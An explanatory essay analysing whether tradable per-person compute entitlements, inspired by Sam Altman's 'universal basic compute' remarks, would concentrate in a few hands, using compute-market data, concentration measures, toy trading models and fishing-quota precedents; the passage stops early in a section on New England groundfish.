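# Would tradable compute entitlements end up in a few hands?

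## What a tradable compute entitlement is, and what it means for one to concentrate

A compute entitlement is a legal or contractual right to a stated amount of compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Some proposals for sharing the gains from AI would give every person an equal entitlement, which they could use, sell or give away. No such scheme exists. The idea comes mostly from remarks Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made in interviews between 2024 and 2026, and none of them amounts to a design.

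Lawyers call the power to sell, lease, pledge or give away a right its alienability. Without it, a person who has no use for compute gains nothing from an entitlement. With it, a few buyers may end up with a great many entitlements, and the equal start may not last. Governments have met this problem before, with fishing quotas, carbon allowances, radio licences and the vouchers that some countries issued when they privatised state firms. (Compute permits, which would cap what firms may run, are a separate idea.)

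### Altman's proposals

Altman raised the idea on the All-In podcast in May 2024, when asked about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with few or no conditions. He wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute". Everybody would get a slice of the compute behind GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research, according to Swell AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*. In the cleaner transcription in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, he adds that people would own "part of the productivity" rather than receive dollars. TechSpot noted at the time that he gave no further detail.

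In July 2025 Altman put numbers on it in a conversation with the comedian Theo Von, transcribed as This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025). He described two possible futures. In one, everybody gets a very capable model for free, and using it makes people richer even though they own none of the machines. In the other, most of the value goes to whoever owns the computing clusters, and society has to find a way to share it. For the second case he offered what he called "a crazy idea". Suppose the world can generate 20 quintillion tokens a year, a token being the small unit of text that a language model reads or writes. Twelve quintillion would go to the market as usual. The other eight quintillion would be divided equally among 8 billion people, who could sell their tokens or pool them for a joint project. He said everybody would get a trillion.

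The division is wrong, because eight quintillion divided by eight billion is one billion, not one trillion. Altman said he was making up the total as he spoke, but the error matters to anyone who takes a trillion tokens each as the size of the proposal, because that would require 400 times the world output he had assumed. *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* (Harvey, 2025) reported the equal share and the right to use, sell or pool it, but left out the figures.

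Altman changed his position again in an interview on 30 April 2026, stepping back from basic income, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, quotes him as wanting collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else" instead, so compute had become one option among several. OpenAI's policy paper that April proposed a public wealth fund. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, covered plans to give Americans equity in AI companies, but no legal mechanism for doing so existed at the time either.

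### The parts of an entitlement

These remarks leave open what a person would own. The lasting part of an entitlement is the standing share, a fixed fraction of whatever compute the scheme distributes each year. Each year the share yields an allotment of compute, which the holder uses, sells or loses. Somebody else very probably owns the hardware.

Selling an allotment and selling a share are very different acts. Take a person whose share yields 20 chip-hours this year, a chip-hour being an hour of work on one H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick. This person sells all 20. Next year the share yields a fresh allotment, and a larger one if the total has grown. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the work of a research institute that tracks AI trends. At that pace the seller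 would receive 60 hours next year and 180 the year after. Had the same person sold the share, the buyer would collect those hours and all the later ones too. (What the hours would fetch is less certain. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, yet tight supply pushed rental prices up by about 30% in early 2026.)

Trade in allotments and trade in shares concentrate compute differently. A company that buys allotments can gather a great deal of compute for a year but must outbid everyone again for the next, whereas a company that buys shares has to buy only once. Long contracts blur this distinction. Someone who sells thirty years of allotments in advance for cash has effectively sold the share, so a ban on share sales would do very little if such contracts remained legal.

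Altman's versions differ on whether the entitlement is an allotment or a share. His 2025 sketch would distribute tokens yearly, and he did not mention whether anyone could sell the right to next year's. In 2024 he spoke of reselling a slice, which sounds like an allotment, and of owning part of the productivity, which sounds like a share. His 2026 phrase, "collective ownership," suggests a lasting stake that individuals might not be able to sell.

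An entitlement also needs a unit, and the token is a poor one. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) puts the energy used per output token at 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours, depending on the size of the model. It also cites an estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance fell from \$60 to \$0.06 per million tokens between late 2021 and late 2024. An entitlement to a million tokens a year at that level of performance would have lost 99.9% of its market value in three years. An entitlement to a fixed fraction of the world's compute capacity would have held its value better, because the fraction yields more tokens as tokens get cheaper.

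Altman dislikes the token as a billing unit. One section of the podcast Cheeky Pint's October interview with him, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), is headed "Token pricing is fake". According to Huxiu's Chinese summary of the conversation, *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), OpenAI had planned to charge by the task for its next generation of models, but customers objected strongly. They preferred a token bill, even a padded one, to a price they could not check. Holders of an entitlement would have the same worry with more at stake, since whoever defines the unit can reduce how much compute they are entitled to.

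Chip-hours are harder to dilute, but most people have no use for a chip without a model to run on it, and the companies with the best models set the terms for using those models.

### How much an equal share would be

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. This unit counts each chip by its peak speed relative to an H100, which is a rough guide to its usefulness. An equal split among about 8.2 billion people would give each person 0.0024 of a chip, which is about 3.5 minutes of one chip's time per day, or 21 hours per year.

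That estimate is generous. Perhaps 16 million of the 20 million were running in data centres by then, which cuts the figure to 2.8 minutes a day. If people received only the 40% set aside for them in Altman's sketch, the full 20 million would give them 1.4 minutes a day. The full 21 hours would be worth \$43 to \$75 a year at the cloud rental prices of \$2 to \$3.50 per chip-hour that Litowitz and colleagues cite. The idea's appeal depends on growth. Three more years of tripling would turn 21 hours into nearly 580, though nobody knows what an hour would then be worth.

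Litowitz and colleagues approach the same quantity through electricity. They want to estimate a "question budget", the number of meaningful queries that humanity can put to AI systems, and they base it on tokens per person per day. They estimate that the world used about 125 in mid-2024, roughly a paragraph. The electricity that went to AI in the United States that year could have supported 44,500, and the upper projection for 2028 would support 225,000, about a novel a day. These capacity figures divide American electricity by the population of the whole world, which makes them too low. They also assume that all the power goes to answering queries, although training takes 30 to 40% of it, which makes them too high.

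The chip count can be converted into tokens for comparison. OpenAI's data centres drew up to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and held about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that power, 3.5 minutes of use takes about 65 watt-hours. *Photons = Tokens* gives a mid-range figure of 0.0005 watt-hours per token, which works out to 130,000 tokens per person per day, between the 2024 and 2028 capacities. Given the spread in energy per token, any figure from 33,000 to 650,000 is defensible.

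At 130,000 tokens a day, a year's total is about 48 million. Altman's corrected figure of one billion is about 20 times that, and his trillion about 20,000 times. Even so, 130,000 tokens a day is far more than the average person uses. Google alone was processing 980 trillion tokens a month by mid-2025, which is only about 4,000 a day per person worldwide.

### Ownership, control and use

Whether entitlements "end up in a few hands" depends on whether one means ownership, control or use. Ownership concentrates when few people hold the rights, control when few parties decide what happens to them, and use when few parties consume the compute. Any of these can happen without the others. If a million people keep their shares but sign a contract that lets one broker manage them all, ownership is as equal as before, but a single firm has control. If the broker then sells the compute to fifty thousand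 small businesses, use is widely spread.

The chip market already shows how far these can be separated. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves both outside and internal customers. OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the compute in operation while owning almost none of it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of some 300,000 H100-equivalents owned by its rival xAI. When Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, OpenAI gets a share of the revenue but does not run the machines. According to the notes to Epoch AI's public dataset *AI Chip Owners*, outside investors jointly own some data centres, and some chips serve as collateral for loans, which could give a lender some control over them if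 the borrower defaults.

Use among individuals is already very unequal. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that Altman said in June 2026 that OpenAI's heaviest user went through about 100 billion tokens a month, and that the company had since found someone elsewhere who used more. At 1.2 trillion tokens a year, OpenAI's heaviest user consumes the equal shares of about 25,000 people. The true multiple is probably lower, because that total likely includes a lot of input text, which takes less compute to process.

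### Measuring concentration

Economists have several standard measures of concentration. Suppose ten people hold one standing share each, and one of them buys out four others. The buyer now has five shares, five people still have one each, and four have none.

| Measure | Definition | Ten equal holders | After the purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top share | Fraction in the hands of the largest holder or holders | 1 ÷ 10 = 10% | 5 ÷ 10 = 50% |
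| Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) | Sum of the squared percentage shares, up to 10,000 for a single holder | 10 × 10² = 1,000 | 50² + 5 × 10² = 3,000 |
| Gini coefficient | Average gap between any two people's holdings, divided by twice the average holding | 0 ÷ 2 = 0 | 1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6 |

The same calculation works for control and use. If the ten people kept ownership of their shares but gave one manager control of them all, the HHI would stay at 1,000 for ownership and rise to 10,000 for control.

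Each measure can mislead. The Gini coefficient depends on who counts as part of the population. A register of current holders would omit the four people who sold, and the coefficient would fall from 0.6 to 0.33. People who sell out then make the distribution look more equal, because they are no longer counted. The HHI barely rises when one person in a very large population acquires a large holding. If a broker bought the shares of 82 million people, 1% of humanity, it would go from almost nothing to 1 out of 10,000. For a worldwide scheme, the top share is the most informative of the three, but only if we also know who manages the shares.

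### Who owns the machines now

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate is based on company disclosures and analysts' figures, and it omits some owners and any chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI puts Google's share at roughly a quarter and Meta's at roughly a tenth, which leaves 36% for the other three. Even if those three held equal shares, the five companies together would add about 1,160 to the HHI (25² + 10² + 3 × 12²).

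Compute use may also be concentrating. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of operating compute at the end of 2025, and both have been growing faster than the industry. If they quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, and it would require the rest of the industry to lose most of its share.

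Equal entitlements would be claims on these same machines. Their value would depend on the owners' prices, terms and solvency, and on which models the owners chose to offer. Weeks objects to the whole approach because the benefit would run through infrastructure that the companies control, which would make people customers, whereas a tax-funded payment would treat them as citizens. A strong statute could partly address this by fixing the terms, but the companies would still own the chips.

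If a government applied Altman's 2025 split to every owner of AI chips, owners would keep 60% of their compute and the other 40% would be distributed as equal entitlements. Before any trading, the five companies would command 43% of the world's compute, down from 71%. If they then bought every entitlement, they would command 83%, because part of the 40% would have come from machines that belong to others. They would return to 71% once they had bought 71% of the entitlements. The sellers would have the money from the sales, which is more than they get from those machines today.

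## Who would sell and who would buy

The five companies that own most AI compute could buy back what a scheme took from them only if holders chose to sell. Whether a holder sells depends on how much one more unit of compute is worth to them and to a potential buyer. Someone who asks a chatbot two questions a week gets almost nothing from an extra chip-hour, while a software company that runs coding agents overnight may profit from its ten-thousandth. Both gain from a trade at any price between those two values. They keep trading until an extra unit is worth the same to each, and by then the company may have bought most of the person's compute.

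### Whether the starting point matters

Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining cost nothing, a business and the people it harms would settle on the same use of resources whether or not the law made the business liable. The law would decide only who paid whom. Montgomery proved a version of this for pollution permits in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (1972). A government fixes the total amount of pollution, hands out permits and lets firms trade them. What a firm would pay for one more permit depends on how much it costs that firm to pollute less, which is the same however many permits it received. So trade leads to the same final distribution of permits however the government first hands them out.

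Hahn and Stavins (2010), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, use the term "independence property" to mean that the final distribution of permits after trading doesn't depend on who received them first. The property matters a great deal in politics because legislators can give permits to groups whose support they need without raising the scheme's cost. If it holds for compute, an equal entitlement would only change who collects the money, not who uses the compute.

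The property requires that there be no transaction costs, such as brokers' fees, paperwork and the time it takes to find a buyer, and no trader large enough to move the price. It also requires that there be no income effects, meaning that moving money from one person to another doesn't change how much of the resource it is efficient to use. Medema (2020), a history of Coase's idea, splits the idea into two claims. The first is that resources end up in efficient use if people are rational and there are no transaction costs. The second is that they end up in the same use from every starting point, which also requires that there be no income effects and that people can pay what a thing is worth to them.

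Firms come closer to meeting these conditions than people do. A power station does not want more permits because it has become richer, but a household that became richer might well want more compute. An equal share is worth \$43 to \$75 a year, which is 4 to 8% of income for someone who lives on \$1,000 a year. They could keep compute that they would never have bought. Equal entitlements would therefore probably spread use a little, mainly among the poorest holders.

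The theory so far applies to yearly allotments, and it is much less useful for predicting who ends up owning the standing shares. If anyone can buy allotments at the going price, a company that needs compute doesn't need to own shares. Shares are then an ordinary investment, and they go to whoever is most patient, is most optimistic about the price of compute, or has the most cash.

### A thousand people and a thousand units

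A small example shows how far trade could move compute. Take a thousand people with one unit each. For each person, let v be the price at which they would want exactly one unit. For 990 ordinary people v is \$1, and for 10 heavy users it is \$100. At a market price p, each person uses

x = (v/p)^e

units, where e is the price sensitivity of demand. If e is 1, a price rise of 1% cuts use by about 1%. If e is 0.5, it cuts use by about 0.5%.

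The price settles where total use equals the thousand units available. With e = 1, this means 990 × (1/p) + 10 × (100/p) = 1,000, so p is \$1.99. An ordinary person keeps about half a unit and sells the rest for 99 cents. Each heavy user ends up with about 50 units, so the top 1% use about half the total.

| Price sensitivity (e) | Price | Ordinary person uses | Ordinary person earns | Heavy user uses | Top 1% share of use | HHI of use |
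|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | \$1.19 | 0.92 | \$0.10 | 9.2 | 9% | 17 |
| 1 | \$1.99 | 0.50 | \$0.99 | 50.3 | 50% | 255 |
| 1.5 | \$4.94 | 0.09 | \$4.49 | 91.0 | 91% | 828 |

The result depends strongly on e, because a heavy user consumes 100^e times as much as an ordinary person, or 10 times as much at e = 0.5 and 1,000 times as much at e = 1.5.

The HHI barely reflects any of this. At e = 1 it is 255, the same as in a market of about 39 equal firms, which looks very competitive. The HHI is a fair measure of the buyers' power over the price, since ten rivals are bidding against one another, but it is a poor guide to whether ordinary people still use compute.

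The initial allocation does not affect how many units each person ends up using here, as Montgomery's result implies. If the ten heavy users had received all thousand units, the price would still be \$1.99 and ordinary people would still use half a unit each, but they would have to pay about \$1 for it. If they could not afford that, they would use less, which is why the result depends on the condition about wealth.

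### How unequal use is today

If the independence property held, nobody would need to estimate v to predict who would use the compute after trade. Each person's share of use in the example depends only on v and e, and neither depends on who received the units. Data on current use would therefore give a forecast, though a rough one, since some people now use AI free of charge, some employers pay for it and prices differ between customers.

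AI use is moderately unequal within a single workplace. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) covers 2,635 users of an AI tool for searching health records. The 20% of users who gave it the most tasks per active day accounted for 62% of the tokens, about six times as many per person as the rest. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports a similar gap among office workers, with those at the 95th percentile sending six times as many messages as the median employee.

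Agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, widen the gap between heavy and light users of AI. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found that only 17.3% of organisational users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, yet it produced most of the output tokens that organisations generated. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* found that the 10% of firms that use AI most generated 2.6 times as many output tokens per active user as the middle 10% in January 2026, and 8.3 times as many by June. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, pointed out to Capelouto (2026), in *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards*, that laggards caught up in earlier technological shifts once the gains were proven. They may do so again. But *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that firms which had adopted ChatGPT's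 business version by June 2025 increased their output tokens nearly fourfold in the following nine months, so laggards would have to catch up with firms whose own use has been growing quickly.

Token use is extremely uneven across the whole customer base. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* reports that the average account on one AI platform had used 15.9 million tokens over its lifetime, while the median account had used only about 289,000. If use followed a lognormal curve (a standard shape for very lopsided quantities) with that average and median, the top 1% of accounts would have used roughly 70% of all tokens. The real share is probably higher, because the paper capped the most extreme accounts before taking the average.

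Spending is also concentrated. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* cites figures from Ramp, a business-payments company, showing that the top 1% of customers provide 80% of enterprise revenue at both developers. In the example, each heavy user would have to consume about 400 times as much as an ordinary person for heavy users to reach an 80% share. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* puts spending at the top 1% of firms at \$7,449 per employee per month. At cloud rental prices, a year of that spending on one employee would buy the full equal shares of 1,200 to 2,100 people.

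Many of these large customers buy compute to serve their own users, though. Two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, accounted for about \$1.2 billion of Anthropic's \$5 billion in annualised revenue in 2025, and both serve large numbers of programmers. Much of the apparent concentration in use is therefore concentration in control over compute that many people use.

The frontier laboratories, which develop the most capable models, would be the largest buyers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30% of operating compute at the end of 2025. Adding the laboratories inside Google and Meta brings the total to probably under half. Everybody else used the rest, including for recommendation systems and for open models, which anyone can download and run.

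### How demand responds to price

Researchers have only recently begun to estimate price sensitivity in this market, mostly with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 32,539 daily observations of open models that several companies host at different prices. A simple comparison gave a sensitivity of 0.55, but that figure is biased because better models cost more and also attract more use. The estimate was 1.08 after the economists adjusted for differences between models, and 1.11 when they compared hosts of the same model on the same day.

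These last two numbers measure how readily customers switch between hosts that sell an identical product, which is not the response that matters for an entitlement market. When a single host cuts its price by 10%, most of its new customers come from competitors, so total use rises much less than that host's sales. OpenRouter's software also steers requests towards cheaper hosts, so part of the measured response is not a human choice. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the whole market's short-run response is well below 1. Lisk (2026), also using OpenRouter data, estimated 0.78 for the average product, not for the whole market.

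A natural experiment in the summer of 2026 shows the same problem. OpenAI discounted two new models, Terra by about 60% and Luna by about 90%. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. At face value, those are price sensitivities of 1.9 and 1.1. But the two models' share of all tokens on the site rose elevenfold, from 0.7% to 7.8%, so total use on the site cannot have grown by more than about a quarter. OpenRouter calculates that about three quarters of the two models' gain in share came at the expense of other developers, but use of those developers' models still rose gently overall. These figures cannot show how much of the extra use was new demand rather than customers switching.

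Some evidence suggests that users respond only weakly to lower prices. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models, which only their developers and chosen partners may run, handled 80% of tokens on average while costing six times as much as open ones. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that the sensitivity of tokens per request to price is about 0.12 using one method, but finds a response in the opposite direction using another.

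Over several years the response is probably larger, because firms take time to find uses for cheap tokens. Litowitz and colleagues argue that each tenfold fall in cost expands the market more than tenfold, much as coal use rose when steam engines became more efficient. They do not estimate this from usage data. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold, but better models and new users account for an unknown part of the growth in demand.

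A short-run e somewhere below 1 does not imply the mild result in the first row of the table, because that row assumes that heavy users' v is only 100 times everybody else's. To reproduce the 80% share at e = 0.5, v would have to be about 157,000 times as high, which is less implausible when one "user" is a company with a million customers. Low price sensitivity helps sellers, because heavy users who cannot easily do without compute bid the price higher. If the top 1% use 80% of the compute after trade, an ordinary person in the example earns about \$4 at e = 1 and nearly \$20 at e = 0.5.

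Everyone in the example pays the same price, but in practice large customers often pay less per token than small ones (TSE Reflect, *How should AI be priced?*, 2026). These discounts would make use even more unequal.

### Trading costs and brokers

Trading costs keep some compute with its original holders. If each unit sold costs 50 cents to trade in the example with e = 1, buyers pay \$2.27, sellers receive \$1.77, and the top 1% use 44% of the compute instead of 50%. The *Resources* article *Transaction Costs and Markets for Pollution Control* adds that the loss exceeds the fees, since some worthwhile trades never happen.

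Whether the initial allocation then matters depends on how the cost of trading changes with the size of the trade. Stavins worked this out in 1995, and Hahn and Stavins summarise his results. If each unit costs the same to trade, the outcome doesn't depend on the initial allocation, provided that the same people remain sellers. If each further unit costs more than the last, the outcome stays closer to the initial allocation. Hahn and Stavins doubt that this is common, because traders can split a large deal into small ones. If each further unit costs less, as when brokers give quantity discounts, an initial allocation further from efficient use leads to an outcome closer to it, because large volumes cost less per unit to trade. Laboratory experiments have supported these predictions.

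An equal split of compute is very far from efficient use, so brokers would handle a lot of trade, but each customer would be small. Someone who sold half of an equal share would receive \$21 to \$38 a year at current rental prices, and \$20 of fees, tax forms and lost time would use up most of that. The obvious ways to avoid that yearly cost are to sell the standing share once or to sign it over to a manager who handles millions of shares. So costs that slow down trade in allotments may speed up the concentration of ownership or control.

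### Compute that is worth more in bulk

In the example, each extra unit is worth less to its user than the one before, and Montgomery's proof relies on a similar assumption. The assumption fails for training. A tenth of a training run produces no model, so the first tenth of the compute is worth nothing without the rest.

Suppose that a laboratory joins the example with e = 1 and needs exactly 300 units for a training run worth \$900. If it buys them, the other 700 units go to the thousand people and the price rises to \$2.84 a unit. This costs the laboratory \$853, less than the run is worth, so it goes ahead. The laboratory and the ten heavy users then consume 65% of the compute, and an ordinary person keeps about a third of a unit and sells the rest for \$1.84. If the run were worth \$800, the laboratory would buy nothing. A modest change in the value of one run can therefore move 30%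 of the compute, which never happens when values decline smoothly.

A good model is also worth more to a company that already has many customers. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), each potential customer pays for a model only if its quality exceeds their own minimum, and the price per token rises with the number of customers whose minimum it meets. Better training therefore raises the price of every token sold afterwards, and the company that sells the most tokens gains the most. Laboratories may already pay extra for large blocks of compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay up to \$15 billion a year for the Colossus 1 data centre and part of its successor. If all of that were for Colossus 1, the rate would be about \$5.70 per chip-hour, well above ordinary cloud prices, but the true rate is lower by an unknown amount.

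### A buyer large enough to move the price

A single buyer can hold the price down in a way that ten heavy users bidding against each other cannot. *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn 1982, published in a journal in 1984) models a market with one large trader and many small ones who take the price as given.

The small traders' demand fixes the price at which they will part with any given quantity. The large trader knows this, and knows that every extra unit it buys raises the price of all the units it buys. So it stops early, while one more unit is still worth more to it than the price. If it starts with X₀ units and ends with X, it chooses X so that

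value of one more unit = p + (rise in p per extra unit) × (X − X₀).

The last term is zero only when X equals X₀, meaning the large trader already holds exactly what it wants and does not trade. With any other initial allocation, the outcome is inefficient and depends on that allocation.

Suppose the ten heavy users merge into one buyer that keeps their ten units. With e = 1, the price at which the 990 ordinary people leave X units to the buyer is 990/(1,000 − X). Hahn's condition then gives X = 385. The price falls from \$1.99 to \$1.61, and an ordinary person's income falls from 99 to 61 cents. The merged buyer uses 39% of the compute, compared with the 50% its ten members would have used if they had competed. Market power on the buying side thus makes use less concentrated, but it also makes ordinary people poorer and gives one buyer control of all the purchased compute.

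A trader that starts with more units than it wants holds some back to raise the price. A broker with the shares of millions of people would be in that position, and so would the cloud companies if they kept 60% of their compute, as in Altman's 2025 sketch.

Hahn and Stavins's review describes two later results that complicate this. The first is that a dominant buyer that competes with other buyers in a second market may purchase more than it needs in order to raise their costs. AI laboratories also compete in a second market, and there are few of them. PYMNTS cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that three companies handle 88% of enterprise use of models through their programming interfaces. The second result is that when permits can be stored, large buyers may be unable to keep the price low, since sellers know that those buyers will need more later. Yearly allotments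 that expire would not protect sellers in this way, but standing shares might if their owners could wait to sell.

### Sellers who need cash or do not know what they have

Many owners would need money sooner than their shares would pay it. A share that yields \$60 a year indefinitely is worth up to \$1,200 to a fund that can borrow at 5%, while someone with credit-card debt at 30% is better off selling it for anything over \$200. If several funds compete, the seller gets close to \$1,200, a good price, but a single fund could pay anything between \$200 and \$1,200. Hahn and Stavins describe a similar problem for firms. Those short of cash cannot make investments that would lower their costs, so a larger allocation of saleable permits helps them. In both cases the initial allocation affects the outcome because money is hard to borrow.

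Sellers may also misjudge what compute is worth to them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* describes an analysis of one million conversations from February 2026, in which people who had used Claude for longer got better results from it. A beginner's v therefore rises with practice instead of staying at \$1, and somebody who sells every allotment from the first year onwards never finds out by how much. Small holders sold early in several voucher privatisations, and sometimes lost a lot of money because they didn't know what their holdings were worth.

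### What sellers gain and what prices miss

The case for letting people sell is strong on its own terms, because nobody loses in the example with e = 1. An ordinary person sells half a unit worth 69 cents to them for 99 cents, a gain of 30 cents. Each heavy user gains about \$294, so the ten of them get 91% of the total benefit. A ban on sales would eliminate that benefit without giving it to anyone else, and it would most hurt holders who need money more than compute.

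Critics of free sale can accept that arithmetic and still object that willingness to pay reflects wealth as well as need, so compute may go to a rich firm's trivial task ahead of a poor student's important one. Heavy use doesn't prove high value either. Fortune's *Buried in OpenAI's latest research* (2026) highlighted a finding by Chatterji and colleagues that, after controlling for other differences between firms, revenue per employee had no significant relation to how much AI employees used. The revenue figures predate the firms' adoption of ChatGPT, so the finding shows that the heaviest users were not simply the most productive firms, but not whether AI later raised productivity.

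A deeper objection to these sales is that wide distribution may have a value that sellers don't take into account. If many people hold compute, they can run models that no large company chooses to offer, and those companies have less power over everybody else. Each sale slightly weakens that protection for everyone, but the seller bears almost none of the loss.

The real disagreement between the two sides is about the size of that loss. Suppose every unit sold harms each of the thousand people by a tenth of a cent, or \$1 in total. Trade should then stop when a unit is worth \$1 more to the buyer than to the seller, which leaves the top 1% with 38% of use instead of 50%. A modest tax on sales would achieve this. A complete ban would be justified only if the harm exceeded \$99 per unit, because the first unit sold is worth \$1 to an ordinary person and \$100 to a heavy user. Nobody has measured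 the harm for compute, and a critic who thinks concentrated control could be very hard to reverse may reasonably put it far above \$1.

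## Fishing quotas: consolidation where large operators have lower costs

Fishing provides a long record of what people do with tradable shares. New Zealand introduced them in 1986, the United States in 1990, and Iceland made its existing quotas fully tradable in 1991. Like compute entitlements, these rights combine a lasting percentage with a yearly amount. Each year a regulator sets a total catch limit for a species, and the holder's percentage, which economists call an individual transferable quota, determines how many tonnes they may land. Someone with 10% of a 10,000-tonne limit may land 1,000 tonnes this year, and 500 next year if the regulator halves the limit. In many schemes the holder can sell the percentage, or keep it and lease out the year's tonnage.

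Regulators usually give the shares free to people who already fish, in proportion to their past catches, because those people would probably block the reform otherwise. The market therefore starts with a few hundred or a few thousand people who hold unequal shares, most of whom own a boat and know what a tonne of fish is worth.

### Why small holders sell

If the only rule is a limit on the total catch, the season closes once the fleet reaches it. Any fish that one boat leaves in the water will go to another, so owners buy bigger engines and everybody fishes at once. *Insights into the performance of Iceland´s ITQ system* (Byrne, 2021) cites herring fishers in British Columbia who moved their boats between fishing grounds by helicopter. Some estimates put the profit that fleets lose through overfishing and surplus boats as high as 60 to 70% of the value of the catch. Guaranteeing each owner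 a share of the catch removes the reason to hurry, and the fleet then needs far fewer boats.

Suppose ten owners each have one boat and an equal share of a 500-tonne limit. A boat can land 100 tonnes a year, earns \$3,000 a tonne after fuel and wages, and costs \$100,000 a year to keep, whether or not it goes to sea. Each owner lands 50 tonnes and makes \$50,000. An owner who also had a neighbour's 50 tonnes could land them with the same boat and make \$200,000. The neighbour's tonnage is therefore worth \$150,000 to that owner but only \$50,000 to the neighbour, who could sell it, scrap the other boat and save its upkeep. Both gain at any price between \$1,000 and \$3,000 a tonne. Five boats end up doing all the fishing, and total profit doubles to \$1 million. The crews of the other five boats lose their jobs and have no quota to sell.

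If the five owners who stop fishing lease out their tonnage every year, the HHI of ownership stays at 1,000 while the HHI of use rises to 2,000. If they sell their shares, both rise to 2,000.

A cut in the catch limit makes the pressure much stronger. With a limit of 250 tonnes, each owner's share yields 25 tonnes and \$75,000, which no longer pays for the boat. Owners who might have preferred to keep fishing now lose \$25,000 a year if they do.

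These savings stop once a boat is full, so they explain why ten boats become five, but not why one company would own all five. A company needs some other advantage to end up with them all, such as cheaper loans, its own processing plant or power over the price.

### Surfclams and ocean quahogs

Surfclams and ocean quahogs are clams that boats dredge from the seabed off the American mid-Atlantic coast. In 1990 they became the first species in the United States with transferable quotas. Spiegel, Connolly and colleagues (2026) describe the fishery's history in *Fair Shares?*, a critical review of American quota schemes for Vermont Law and Graduate School. They wrote it in consultation with an alliance of fishing groups, and one reviewer was a member of the Catch Shares Reform Coalition, so it is not neutral, but many of its figures come from the government's own reviews.

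The surfclam fishery was already very unequal before trading began. A few companies that both caught and processed clams dominated it, and many small owner-operators depended on them financially. When regulators introduced tradable quota, they divided it among boat owners. They allocated 80% by each boat's average catch from 1979 to 1988, leaving out the two worst years and counting the four best years twice. The other 20% depended on boat size, a rough measure of the owner's investment. Hired captains received nothing, even though many had caught the clams that the allocation was based on.

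From then on, holders could sell or lease their quota to anyone. The scheme set no limit on how much one company could own, and banks could take shares as collateral for loans. The number of boats fell quickly, and within seven years crew jobs fell from around 600 to around 250. Most of the remaining boats fished more quota than their owners held, and owners often deducted the cost of leasing the extra from the crew's share of the revenue.

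Many small firms kept their quota and leased it out because they could earn more that way than by running their boats. The National Marine Fisheries Service, the federal agency in charge, reviewed the fishery in 2009, after nineteen years of unrestricted trade. Ownership of surfclam quota was only mildly concentrated, and ownership of quahog quota was relatively unconcentrated. Use of both was highly concentrated, because the larger companies leased quota in addition to what they owned. Ownership records alone would therefore have understated the effect of trade.

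When demand for clams fell in the late 2000s, many of the small firms that leased out their quota struggled to find anyone to lease it.

In 2015 the agency found that the scheme broke federal law because it had no limit on excessive shares. Regulators added limits in 2022, thirty-two years after trading began. No company may own more than 35% of the surfclam quota or 40% of the quahog quota. The yearly limits on fishing, which count leased quota, are 65% for surfclams and 70% for quahogs. When the limits took effect, no company had ever exceeded the ownership limits. The limits would allow three companies to own all the quota (for surfclams, at 35%, 35% and 30%, an HHI of 3,350) and two companies to do all the fishing (for surfclams, at 65% and 35%, an HHI of 5,450).

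### New England groundfish

New England has a much older fishery for cod, haddock, flounder and other fish that live near the seabed. Its regulators spent the 1990s and 2000s cutting the number of days each boat could spend at sea. In 2010 they let owners avoid those limits by joining a "sector", a self-governing group that receives a yearly tonnage based on its members' combined catch from 1996 to 2006. Members can lease tonnage to one another informally, and sectors can trade it between themselves if the government approves.

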